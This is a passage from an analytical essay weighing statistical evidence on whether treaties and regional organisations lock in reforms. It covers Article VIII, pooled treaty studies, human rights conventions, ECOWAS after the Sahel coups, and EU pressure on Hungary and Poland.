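The matching estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of just below zero to 36 points for the year of acceptance and 4 to 43 points for the year after. Simmons and Hopkins could find matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 countries, and the matched countries were unusual in that about two-thirds of them still restricted payments in the year before they accepted. Since the Fund generally did not let a country accept Article VIII while it had restrictions in place, part of the estimated effect may come from countries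 lifting restrictions in order to qualify.

The matching study also ends one year after acceptance, too soon to show whether the promise would bind a later government. Article VIII probably restrains countries a little at first, though by much less than the raw 50 points. None of these estimates shows that the restraint lasts.

### Hidden differences between members and non-members

Matching works only if the researcher has measured everything important. Lupu argues in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* that researchers must also account for which treaties a state prefers. He estimates these preferences from the treaties each state has joined, much as an analyst can place legislators on a scale from their votes. He then compares members of a treaty with non-members that seemed about as likely to join. This captures some of the political will that other methods miss, although a state's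 past ratifications may be a poor guide to a government that has just taken office.

*Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (2016) shows how serious the problem could be. The study reran published statistical analyses of subjects such as torture, civil war and infant mortality, adding membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor as a possible cause. Membership had a statistically significant association with the outcome in 33 per cent of 94 replications, whereas chance alone should produce about 5 per cent at the usual threshold. Some of these associations may reflect real effects, since trade rules could plausibly affect economic growth, but the rate was still 21 per cent when the study left out economic outcomes.

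Its simulations produced the same problem in an artificial world of 100 countries over 30 years, where the treaty was designed to have no effect. When compliance was a continuous score, matching still found a significant effect in at least 85 per cent of runs. Comparing each country only with itself over time helped in some cases, but did worse than no correction when the hidden influence was a worldwide trend. These rates are high because the simulations included strong hidden selection, so they don't estimate the error rate of real studies.

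No method removes every hidden difference, but a researcher can estimate how large the difference would have to be to produce the whole result. If a hidden influence as strong as the measured ones could produce it, the finding is weak. These sensitivity tests are useful but can give conflicting results. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* treats the finding that WTO membership raises tax revenue as false and the finding that demanding entry terms raise trade as true, yet the first came out as more robust on one common version of the test.

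### Pooling the evidence

Article VIII is one clause of one treaty, but Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to assess treaties in general, using methods from medical research. Co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that they searched about 24,000 records. They found 224 relevant studies, of which only 82 reported their results in enough detail to pool. Those 82 contained 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties.

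Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. On average, the estimates showed no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty, including an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

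The review also compared treaty designs in every field except trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only feature under the negotiators' control that was linked to better results. The review found no such link for provisions on complaints, oversight or transparency. Its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement among the planned analyses.

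This seems to support Downs, Rocke and Barsoom over the managerialists, who expected much from transparency, but negotiators do not include enforcement clauses at random. States may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. They may also insist on sanctions where the temptation to cheat is greatest, which would make enforcement look less effective. The pooled data cannot show which bias is larger.

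The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, so Hoffman and colleagues converted each result to a common scale, the Z-score. A Z-score is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. If one treaty cuts child labour by 6 points with a standard error of 2, and another raises trade by 15 per cent with a standard error of 5, both results have a Z-score of 3.

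The drawback of Z-scores is that they mostly reflect how clearly a study detected an effect, rather than its size or importance. A treaty that cut war deaths by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 12 percentage points, would score about 1.7. One that cut customs paperwork by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, would score 5. Trade produces plentiful data every year, so even small effects are easy to detect. Wars are rare, and a treaty that prevented one would leave little to measure.

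An average near zero can also hide treaties that work. Three treaties that score 3 and three that score −3 average zero. A field may contain some strong agreements and many declarations that nobody expected to matter. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance may lack rigorous studies.

The finding on security deserves particular caution because the review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. A good comparison group is also hard to find for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because nearly every state has joined it.

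The good result for trade is also less secure than it appears. Poirier and Hoffman report that two of the largest intended effects on social outcomes came from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, which studies linked to less child labour and easier migration. Links of this kind turned up suspiciously often in the replications described above, where false positives were most common for economic outcomes. Hoffman and colleagues rated only 2 of the 82 studies as having a serious risk of bias, which seems generous given how hard hidden selection is to deal with. But trade treaties have other evidence in their favour, including the way they are enforced, so the finding may well be right.

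Studies also tended to find larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may itself change how governments behave. Selection could also explain the pattern. Governments often sign just after changing policy for other reasons, as many countries did with Article VIII, so signatories may differ most from other states at that moment. Under either explanation, an effect that is largest at signature gives little reason to expect a treaty to bind a government twenty years later.

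### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are the hardest case for the claim that treaties change behaviour, because other states rarely punish breaches and most UN human rights treaties are easy to join.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World: The Paradox of Empty Promises* (2005), studied government repression from 1976 to 1999 and found that governments often ratified human rights treaties for show. Ratification did not lead governments to treat people better, and some became more repressive afterwards. The paradox is that these promises could still help indirectly. Countries with closer links to international campaign groups treated people better, and the spread of the treaties had helped to make those groups' demands legitimate.

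A later review by Hafner-Burton, quoted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, similarly found that ratifying the UN's covenant on civil and political rights had no clearly discernible general effect on protection from abuses such as torture and political killing. Scholars were still arguing about the methods, however. Using his approach, Lupu found that the convention on discrimination against women had improved respect for women's rights, but he found no significant effect for the covenant or the convention against torture.

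Simmons thinks that such averages mix countries where a treaty could change behaviour with countries where it could not. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), she argues that treaties matter when people at home can use them. A treaty can put an issue on a government's agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court, and give campaigners a promise to hold ministers to. In a stable dictatorship, the courts will not help and protest is too dangerous. In an old democracy, most people already have the rights in question and gain little by organising around a treaty. She found the clearest improvements in countries that were partly democratic or in transition, where people had both a reason to make demands and some chance of success.

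This explanation is plausible and is an example of the domestic condition described in the previous section, but selection could produce the same pattern. A government in the middle of a democratic transition may both ratify a treaty and stop torturing prisoners because different people are in charge. Simmons tried to control for this statistically, but the timing of such changes is hard to measure.

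Fariss raised a different difficulty in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014). Most studies use scores based on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. Over the decades, both have found better information, looked in more places and counted more kinds of mistreatment as abuse. A country can therefore improve while its score stays the same or gets worse.

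Suppose a government tortures 1,000 people in one year and 600 in a year two decades later. If monitors document 30 per cent of the cases in the first year and 70 per cent in the second, their reports will show a rise from 300 to 420. A researcher who trusts the reports will conclude that torture rose by 40 per cent, when it fell by 40 per cent. If the government ratified a treaty in between, the treaty will seem to have made torture more common.

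Fariss estimated how the standard had shifted by comparing the annual reports with records of specific events, such as mass killings. Researchers can revise these records as new evidence appears. His corrected scores showed that respect for these rights had improved on average since the early 1980s, and that ratifying the convention against torture was associated with better treatment, whereas in the uncorrected scores it had been associated with worse treatment.

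This answers the claim that ratification makes matters worse, but it does not establish that treaties caused the improvement. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that long-term trends can make human rights treaties appear effective. Countries almost never withdraw from these treaties, so the number of members keeps rising. If human rights scores rise over the same decades, a simple analysis will find a correlation even if something else, such as growing wealth or the end of the Cold War, caused both. Fariss's correction to the scores makes it more plausible that treaties help, but it also strengthens the upward trend, which can make treaties appear to help when they don't.

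The evidence is therefore better for Simmons's conditional account than for a general effect. But she finds that treaties help most in countries in transition, where a hostile successor government can also most easily stop them from helping.

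## Regional organisations and the survival of new democracies

A new democracy that fears its own generals or a future strongman can seek protection from a regional organisation. Unlike most UN human rights treaties, these organisations often provide benefits they can withdraw, such as a vote, loans or access to a common market. They are a hard test of lock-in because the people who overthrow a democracy have usually made no promise to preserve it.

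In *Democracy from Above*, Pevehouse (2005) made the best-known case that regional organisations help new democracies survive. He found that membership of these organisations was statistically associated with democratisation, and expected the benefit to come from those whose members are mostly democracies. In his account, domestic leaders use membership to change how democracy benefits or harms the groups that could bring it down, especially business elites and the military. For example, a factory owner who dislikes the new government may still oppose a coup that would close his export market.

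Organisations made up of democracies do not always respond when a member's democracy is overthrown. When army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, the European Community suspended the country's associate membership. But NATO, which Greece also belonged to, put no pressure on the new rulers, although the preamble to its treaty refers to democracy.

Even when an organisation responds, its influence is hard to separate from that of its strongest member. In May 1993 President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala suspended the constitution and the legislature, and by June he was out of office, largely because the army had turned against him. Pevehouse gives some of the credit to the Organization of American States (OAS), whose secretary-general had flown in to warn Serrano's supporters that the country could become isolated. Poast and Urpelainen (2015), in *How International Organizations Support Democratization*,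 object that the United States was cutting aid and threatening Guatemala's trade preferences at the same time. The officers may have been responding to that pressure rather than to the OAS.

### Memberships and reversals

In *Democratization and International Organizations*, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2006) compared democratic openings that lasted with those that did not. They scored countries from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic), and called an organisation democratic if its members averaged at least 7. Between 1965 and 2000 they counted 380 five-year episodes in which a country moved towards democracy. In 47 of them, about one in eight, the country moved back towards autocracy over the next five years.

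| | Countries that did not turn back | Countries that turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 333 | 47 |
| Democratic organisations the country belonged to, on average | 1.65 | 0.60 |
| Democratic organisations it had newly joined, on average | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The gap remained when Mansfield and Pevehouse lowered the threshold for a democratic organisation to 6 or 5. But they controlled for no other factors, and they call the test preliminary. When Spain and Portugal became democracies in the 1970s, they had rich democratic neighbours that had built organisations they could hope to join. A West African country that held its first free election had no such neighbours or organisations nearby. The neighbours and their money might explain the whole difference in the table. The five-year windows also appear to overlap, so one country's transition can count several times, and the 380 episodes contain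 much less information than 380 separate cases would.

Mansfield and Pevehouse also tested whether countries that gained more memberships in a given year were more likely to democratise in the following five years. They found no effect, which suggests that the number of memberships matters little for getting democracy started. This does not refute Pevehouse's claim, which depends on who the other members are, because the test counted organisations of every kind and concerned how democracies begin.

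### Survival and consolidation

A democracy can last for years without being safe. Political scientists call a democracy consolidated when no serious group would try to take power except through elections. Nobody can observe this directly. Similarly, some patients in remission are cured and others will relapse, but for years doctors cannot tell them apart.

Suppose 100 countries become democracies in the same year. Fifty are consolidated and will never revert, while each of the other fifty has a 10 per cent chance of reverting each year. International organisations could help either by consolidating ten more countries at the start or by halving the yearly risk for the vulnerable ones.

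| | Still democratic after 10 years | Still democratic after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 67 | 50 |
| Ten more countries consolidate | 74 | 60 |
| Yearly risk falls from 10 to 5 per cent | 80 | 54 |

Lowering the risk of breakdown saves more democracies at first, but most of those it saves eventually fall anyway, so consolidation is more useful to a government that wants a commitment to last.

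Poast and Urpelainen used a split-population model, which uses this difference in timing. One equation estimates the chance that a country is consolidated, and the other estimates the risk of reversal for a country that is not. The model fits both together, using how long each period of democracy lasted and whether it ended in a reversal. Poast and Urpelainen first modelled which organisations countries choose to join, then used the result to correct for that choice.

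The study covered 79 countries and 34 democratic reversals between 1965 and 2001, and counted the organisations each country had joined since becoming democratic. An increase from 25 organisations to about 27 was associated with a 10 per cent rise in the estimated likelihood of consolidation, or 28 per cent for countries previously under military rule. The study found no clear effect on reversals in unconsolidated democracies.

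They had expected this pattern, because most organisations are good at slow, technical work and have no troops. In 2008, for example, the OAS began helping Panama's electoral tribunal set up a certified quality management system. This would not stop a coup, but over time it could make elections harder to dispute. Only 31 of 654 OAS country projects between 1992 and 2010 were meant to prevent domestic political crises, and even those responded to crises that had already passed.

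The result on reversals depends on which version of the model is used. Poast and Urpelainen tried three others. For countries without a military past, membership appeared to have no effect on reversals in one, to reduce them in another and to increase them in the third. They warn against drawing firm conclusions from these results. The data contain so few reversals that the study cannot rule out that organisations prevent some of them.

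The result on consolidation is steadier, but democracies that survive have more time to accumulate memberships, because the count of new memberships starts at zero when a country becomes democratic and returns to zero after a reversal. Poast and Urpelainen respond that countries join the most organisations in their early democratic years. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the total still grows whenever a surviving democracy joins another organisation.

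### How membership can damage a democracy

Meyerrose (2026), in *Eroding Democracy from the Outside In*, argues that powerful organisations have made democratic backsliding more likely. Presidents and ministers represent their countries in these organisations and control much of the money that comes from them. They can also agree to binding decisions there with little supervision from parliament, which must then accept them. Once outsiders have settled much of economic policy, parties have less to offer voters on jobs or taxes, so they compete over national identity instead, as Meyerrose explained in *Five Questions on the State of Democracy in Europe* (2024). These changes leave parties and parliament too weak to stop a leader who tries to hold on to power.

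Meyerrose thinks that giving up freedom to make a promise believable can weaken the domestic institutions that are supposed to defend that promise, which is awkward for the lock-in theory.

Meyerrose followed 81 countries, all democratic in 1996, until 2022. Using data on 76 organisations, she counted each country's memberships in those with more power than average. An organisation could qualify because its members make binding decisions together, because it has bodies independent of governments, such as the European Court of Human Rights, or because it covers many policy areas. Her outcome variable was the change in a country's liberal democracy score over the next five years. This score reflects courts, individual rights and checks on the executive as well as elections.

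Among the newer democracies, more memberships in any of these groups were associated with a later decline in the score. When she added 19 long-established democracies, the link was clear after five years only for organisations whose members decide together, and after seven years for the others. She takes this as a sign that older institutions resist the pressure longer. *The Unintended Consequences of Democracy Promotion*, her article on organisations associated with promoting democracy, also links membership to backsliding, weaker checks on executives and narrower policy choices in new democracies.

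Meyerrose controls for several rival explanations, including wealth, political polarisation and the change in a country's score over the previous five years, since a government might improve its democracy just long enough to join. Her models still rely partly on comparing different countries, so lasting, unmeasured differences between them could explain some of the link. Most of the changes in her data are also small. The average five-year change is almost exactly zero, and she counts any decline as backsliding, which includes about 47 per cent of the observations. Her results are therefore better evidence about gradual decline than about the collapse of democracies.

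Membership can also help autocratic governments. Cottiero and Haggard (2022), in *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule*, studied autocracies between 1951 and 2010. For each country, they measured how autocratic its fellow members were, on average, across its regional organisations. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a fall of about 0.3 points on a ten-point democracy scale over five years. The effect is small, and the link may arise because committed autocrats seek one another out, although Cottiero and Haggard tried to correct for this. They found no such link among democracies.

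Among 29 of the most autocratic regional organisations, 24 had agreements on police cooperation, which can help a government reach opponents who have fled abroad. Twenty had sent election observers to member states, and observers from such bodies sometimes endorse rigged results. Twelve had intervened militarily in a member state.

In 2011, as protests threatened Bahrain's monarchy, Saudi-led troops entered the country on behalf of the Gulf Cooperation Council, an organisation of Gulf monarchies. The council also promised Bahrain $10 billion over ten years for housing and infrastructure. Bahrain's democracy score fell sharply afterwards. Poast and Urpelainen are right that most organisations cannot use military force, but some can when their members agree on whom to protect.

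Cottiero and Haggard count rules against coups among the ways organisations can support autocrats. Such rules protect whoever is in office, including a president who stole the last election.

### Coups and gradual erosion

The studies appear to contradict one another, but they differ in almost everything they measure.

| Study | Countries and years | What it counts | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
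| Mansfield and Pevehouse | Democratising countries, 1965–2000 | Organisations whose members are mostly democratic | Members turned back less often, with no controls |
| Poast and Urpelainen | 79 newer democracies, 1965–2001 | All organisations joined since democratisation | Consolidation more likely, effect on reversals unclear |
| Meyerrose | 81 democracies, 1996–2022 | Organisations with above-average power | Liberal democracy scores fell, especially in newer democracies |
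| Cottiero and Haggard | Autocracies, 1951–2010 | How autocratic the other members are | Autocracies became slightly more autocratic |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably the kind of reversal they measure. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *Backsliding*, observe that attacks on democracy increasingly come from elected governments rather than coups. A country might join ten organisations, go twenty-five years without a coup, and then elect a president who fills the courts with allies while still holding reasonably free elections. Poast and Urpelainen would record a democracy that has survived, but the country's score would fall in Meyerrose's data. Membership could have discouraged the generals and helped the president, in which case both studies would be right.

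The studies also count different organisations. Poast and Urpelainen include both organisations that take decisions away from parliament, such as those that set budget rules, and organisations that don't, such as those that train election officials. Meyerrose counts only the more powerful organisations. Her study period also begins near the end of theirs, when many new democracies had belonged to powerful organisations for only a few years.

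Poast and Urpelainen think that organisations strengthen domestic institutions, but Meyerrose thinks that powerful ones weaken them. A fair test would apply both measures of democracy to the same countries, years and organisations.

Pevehouse's condition that the other members be democratic can also stop holding after a country has joined. Debre and Sommerer (2023), in *Weathering the Storm?*, tracked the members of 73 organisations. The members' average democracy score fell in 16 organisations in the ten years to 2010 and in 62 in the ten years to 2020. Most of these declines were small, and most organisations that had been democratic on average remained so. But organisations in which every member is a democracy have disappeared, and where decisions require consensus, one or two backsliding governments may be able to block a penalty.

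### Suspension

Many organisations can suspend a member that breaks its democratic commitments. The suspended member typically loses its seat or its vote but is still bound by its obligations, and the other members can offer to readmit it in return for elections.

Coups are the easiest cases for a regional organisation to deal with, because they happen on a known date and the new ruler was plainly not elected. It is harder to act against an elected government that packs a court, since that government can claim that it is acting lawfully and use its seat in the organisation to defend itself.

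Regional organisations punish some violations and ignore others, including in regions where most countries are democratic, as Donno points out in *Who Is Punished?* (2010). In *Credible Commitments?* (2019), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute this selectivity to both geopolitics and the organisations' own rules. Members have reason to be lenient towards an ally or a supplier they depend on, and when a decision requires wide agreement, the violator's friends can block it. In 2022 the Council of Europe suspended Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, but the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which normally works by consensus, did not.

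In another study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that suspension damages a country's reputation, especially if the country is economically weak, and that the damage comes mainly from suspensions by organisations with highly democratic members. But suspension alone did not change a country's level of democracy or bring forward its next election.

These results cover only penalties that organisations imposed. If fear of suspension deters a general from staging a coup, there is no suspension to study, so the threat may achieve more than the penalty. The threat will deter him less if he has seen other generals go unpunished after coups.

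### The coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted a protocol in 2001 that rejects taking power by unconstitutional means. By the 2010s its members were democratic enough, on average, for Debre and Sommerer to move ECOWAS from their intermediate group to their democratic one. Soldiers then seized power in Mali in 2020 and 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger in 2023.

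ECOWAS suspended all three countries, but its other penalties varied. Burkina Faso did not face a general trade embargo. In January 2022, after Mali's rulers proposed to put off elections for years, the other members closed their borders with Mali, stopped most trade and froze the state's assets at the regional central bank. They lifted these sanctions in July, when the junta promised to hand over power by March 2024, but the junta did not keep that promise.

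In Niger, ECOWAS imposed similar sanctions within days of the coup and went further by threatening to use force unless the soldiers restored President Mohamed Bazoum within a week. It did not invade when the deadline passed. ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024, and Bazoum did not return to office.

The military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS with immediate effect. The ECOWAS treaty requires a year's notice, and they formally left on 29 January 2025. The notice period gave ECOWAS time to negotiate, but the three governments did not change their minds.

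Two of the five binding conditions held in these cases. Everyone saw the breach, and the other members punished it, at least for a time. But the soldiers stood to gain control of the state, and stepping down could have meant prison. Domestic pressure also worked against ECOWAS. In January 2022 large crowds in Mali protested against the sanctions, which let the junta present itself as the country's defender against foreign interference.

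Leaving ECOWAS was also less disruptive than it first appeared. To avoid hurting travellers and traders, ECOWAS said the three countries' citizens could keep moving freely across its borders and their goods would still receive preferential treatment for the time being. The three also stayed in the separate West African monetary union, which shares a currency and a central bank. They had already formed a mutual defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States, in 2023, so each military government can expect help from the other two, the kind of support Cottiero and Haggard describe.

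At the start of 2026, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger were still outside ECOWAS, and talks about their future relations with it were unfinished. Their military rulers had given themselves terms that run until 2029 or 2030. The departures also make later statistics harder to interpret, because removing three military governments raises the average democracy score of ECOWAS members without any country becoming more democratic.

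ECOWAS has had more success when an elected leader could still ask for help. In January 2017 its troops entered the Gambia after President Yahya Jammeh lost an election and refused to step down, and he left within days. In December 2025, when soldiers in Benin announced on television that they had taken power, the elected government still controlled most of the army. Nigerian aircraft helped the government defeat them, and ECOWAS ordered troops to deploy in support. In Niger, by contrast, the president was already a prisoner, and restoring him would have meant a war with the country's army.

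## Reform before and after joining the European Union

Hungary and Poland, once among the most admired of the European Union's new members, both backslid after joining, Hungary for sixteen years and Poland for eight. They did so even though membership should be more likely to lock in reforms in the European Union (EU) than in other regional organisations. The EU demands more of candidates, offers its members more, and has a court whose rulings bind governments. Leaving the EU would also put Hungary's or Poland's main export market at risk, whereas Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger could leave ECOWAS and keep their trade preferences, at least for a time.

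### Leverage before and after entry

Conditionality means making a benefit depend on specified reforms. In 1993 the EU's leaders announced that former communist countries could join if they had stable democratic institutions, the rule of law, protection for minorities and a working market economy, and could apply existing EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, checks each candidate's progress, and every member government must approve the treaty admitting it.

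In 1997 the EU's leaders left Slovakia out of the first round of entry talks because they objected to how its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, treated his opponents and the country's minorities. He lost office after the 1998 election, the new government changed course, and Slovakia caught up in time to join with its neighbours in 2004. Slovak voters had other reasons to want him gone, but the opposition could also tell them that his conduct had kept Slovakia out of the talks.

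Conditionality is powerful before entry because the reward is large, most of it comes at the end, and any existing member can withhold it. Once a country joins, it has its reward, and the treaties give the other members no power to expel it. They can still penalize it for a breach, but the most serious penalty needs the agreement of all the other governments, so any one of them can block it.

Before candidates joined, the European Union could refuse them membership if they did not reform. Once they were members, they risked only being penalised for breaking the rules, and breaches might go unnoticed. If they had reformed only to gain membership, one would expect them to have begun undoing their reforms soon after joining.

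### The first years of membership

Levitz and Pop-Eleches (2010), in *Why No Backsliding?*, looked for such a reversal. Eight post-communist countries joined the EU in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. They compared these ten countries with the other former communist countries, 28 in all, from 1990 to 2007. They measured yearly changes in ratings from the World Bank and from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on democracy.

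| Average yearly change (positive means improvement) | EU hopefuls before candidacy | During candidacy | After joining, to 2007 | Non-candidates, 2004–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political rights and civil liberties | 0.602 | 0.049 | 0.176 | 0.000 |
| Government effectiveness | 0.086 | 0.036 | −0.008 | 0.011 |
| Control of corruption | 0.056 | 0.021 | −0.020 | 0.013 |
| Political stability | 0.046 | 0.048 | −0.045 | 0.056 |

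The ratings use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a row. Reform clearly slowed after entry, and political stability fell. The improvement in political rights is less impressive than it looks, because Freedom House raised the scores of almost all the new members in the year they joined, "for no apparent reason except that they had joined".

Simple averages also put countries that have already reformed at a disadvantage, because a country near the top of a scale has little room to rise. When Levitz and Pop-Eleches controlled for this, for the passage of time and for historical differences such as religion and previous statehood, the new members still did better than the non-candidates on political rights, elections and government effectiveness, and probably on corruption. They concluded that the new members were "coasting along" rather than backsliding.

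Levitz and Pop-Eleches were less confident that the EU had caused the earlier reforms, because it chose candidates that already looked likely to succeed. When they tried to correct for this selection effect, the estimated effect of conditionality before entry became much weaker, especially for the quality of government. The result for the years after entry did not change. They acknowledged that there may have been little backlash because the candidates had not gone far beyond what they would have done anyway. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, the commitment may have been shallower than it appeared.

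They also explain how the EU could have kept some influence after granting membership, its largest reward. Members receive much more EU money than candidates, and the Commission can attach conditions to it. Countries that received more aid tended to improve faster on political rights and government effectiveness, though not on corruption. Controlling for aid reduced the estimated advantage of being a candidate by about a fifth. Countries that traded more with the EU also made faster progress on democracy and corruption, but trade did not explain why candidates and members did better than other countries.

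Personal ties abroad had a surprisingly strong association with reform. Countries whose citizens travelled abroad more often, or lived in western Europe in larger numbers, made faster progress against corruption. A July 2008 survey of 1,200 Bulgarians suggested a reason. Respondents who had travelled or worked in the West, or whose relatives had, were more politically active and less satisfied with their government's efforts against crime and corruption. They saw corruption as no more common than other Bulgarians did, so contact with the West seems to have made them expect more of their politicians.

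Officials in Brussels and the new member states also told Levitz and Pop-Eleches about peer pressure. They said no minister wanted to represent the country with the "silly government", as other Europeans supposedly called Poland's under the Kaczyński brothers. One interviewee said that about 80 per cent of Polish voters in Britain opposed the brothers' coalition in the 2007 election, which it lost.

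### Hungary and Poland turn back

Levitz and Pop-Eleches's data ended in 2007, and they said it was too early to know what effect the economic crisis that began in 2008 would have. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote in Hungary and two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution on its own. It wrote a new constitution, redesigned the electoral system and filled supposedly independent offices with its own people. In *What Orbán's departure means for Hungary and for Europe*, Csaky (2026) writes that by 2026 these offices included the public prosecutor, the audit office, the media authority and the whole Constitutional Court. She calls the result a hybrid regime with elections that were "free but unfair".

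In Poland, the Law and Justice party won both the presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015. Because it lacked the votes to amend the constitution, the party took over the court that interprets it. The party also gained control of the council that nominates judges and created a chamber to discipline them.

Hungary's and Poland's democracy ratings both fell in Freedom House's *Nations in Transit*, one of the sources Levitz and Pop-Eleches used. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 7 the most democratic, Hungary dropped from about 5.6 in the 2010 edition to 4.0 in the 2020 edition, when Freedom House stopped classifying it as a democracy. Poland dropped from about 5.8 in 2015 to 4.6 in 2021.

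Aid, trade and travel connected both countries closely to western Europe but did not prevent any of this. Aid may even have helped Orbán. In tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac*, Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian social democrat in the European Parliament, argues that he could not have built his "mafia state" without European money. A government that controls the prosecutors and the audit office can steer EU-funded contracts to its friends. Easy travel also lets people who are angry with their government move to Vienna or London instead of organising against it.

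Meyerrose thinks that accession itself strengthened executives. Ministers and officials negotiated entry, and parliaments then had to pass a huge body of EU law quickly, with little scope to change it. This account fits Levitz and Pop-Eleches's finding that candidacy had no clear effect on the rating for courts and the legal framework, the institutions that Orbán and Law and Justice later attacked. But Estonia and Slovenia went through the same process without a comparable collapse, so accession cannot be the whole explanation.

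Bulgaria and Romania offer a comparison because the EU continued to monitor them after they joined. It still had doubts about their courts and their efforts against corruption, so the Commission published regular reports on Bulgaria until 2019 and on Romania until 2022. Their accession treaties also allowed it to freeze funds, and in 2008 it withheld several hundred million euros from Bulgaria, which permanently lost part of the money. In 2012, after the Commission objected, Romania's government dropped a change to the referendum rules that would have made it easier to remove the president.

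Neither country declined as far as Hungary, but monitoring did not guarantee good government. In February 2026, Hungary and Bulgaria shared last place among EU members in Transparency International's corruption index (Wahl, *Hungary*, 2026). The comparison with Hungary also cannot show that monitoring protected democracy in either country, because neither had a single party win the two-thirds majority that let Fidesz rewrite Hungary's constitution.

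### Article 7 and the courts

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the members to suspend some of a state's rights, including its vote. Four-fifths of the member governments can declare that there is a clear risk of a serious breach of the Union's values, but the declaration carries no penalty. All the other governments must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists before the members can suspend a state's vote.

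The EU has opened the Article 7 procedure only twice. The Commission began it against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to veto penalties against the other, which was possible because the rule excludes only the accused member from the vote. Neither case reached sanctions, and member governments never voted on whether there was a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values.

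The Commission can take a state to the Court of Justice of the European Union without a vote of the member states. If the state ignores a ruling, the Court can fine it. This works best when the Court acts before the damage is done. In 2012 Orbán's government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many of the most senior. The Court ruled against the change that November, but by then other judges had taken over many of the leading posts. When Poland tried something similar with its Supreme Court in 2018, the Court ordered a halt within months, before it had decided the case, and Poland reinstated the judges by the end of the year.

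Fines have had less consistent results. In 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended its disciplinary chamber for judges, and later halved the rate. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland, and the total passed €500 million. Poland replaced the chamber in 2022, but critics doubted that the new one was independent. In 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day, for ignoring a ruling on asylum seekers. By Hungary's election in April 2026, the total had passed €800 million, and Orbán's government had not complied.

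Nine days after that election, on 21 April, the Court found for the first time that a state had breached the values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which include human dignity, equality and respect for minorities. The case concerned a 2021 Hungarian law that restricted what children could see or read about homosexuality and transgender people. Wahl points out that under the ruling judges can apply these values directly, though only to manifest and particularly serious breaches.

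The ruling could partly make up for the weakness of Article 7, since the Commission can now sue over an attack on the Union's basic values without a vote by other governments. Such a suit would still take time. The Court ruled almost five years after the law passed, and by then Orbán had already lost.

### Freezing the money

Since 2021, a rule has let member governments suspend EU payments to a country when weaknesses in its rule of law put EU money at risk. They decide by a weighted majority, so one friendly government cannot block a suspension. They first used the rule in December 2022, suspending €6.3 billion meant for Hungary's poorer regions because of problems with public contracts, corruption and conflicts of interest.

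The Commission also held back other regional funds and Hungary's share of the EU's Covid-19 recovery fund. To get the money, Hungary had to meet 27 main conditions. About €17 billion remained frozen when Orbán lost office. Csaky estimates that this sum and a further €17 billion in defence loans available to Hungary together equalled about 14 per cent of the country's yearly output, so the frozen funds alone were worth about 7 per cent.

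This pressure led to some reforms even while Orbán was in power. His government created an authority to detect misuse of EU funds and gave a judges' council more influence over the courts. In December 2023 the Commission responded to the judicial changes by releasing about €10 billion. It did so the day before a summit at which the other leaders needed Orbán not to veto membership talks with Ukraine, and many of them suspected a bargain. In April 2026 Csaky expected the Court to find that the Commission had broken EU law by releasing the money.

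The episode shows why penalties between members are hard to sustain. The governments that punish a violator also need its vote on sanctions, budgets and foreign policy, so a violator with a veto can offer its vote in exchange for relief from the penalties.

The Commission also had reason to treat Fidesz gently in earlier years. Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, until 2021, and the group gained from its seats. Dobrev accuses her colleagues in that group of looking away for more than ten years.

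### Repair after an election

On 12 April 2026 the centre-right Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament. It received about 53 per cent of the vote, on a turnout of 79 per cent. Fidesz had built an electoral system that rewarded the largest party, and that system gave Tisza enough seats to amend the constitution.

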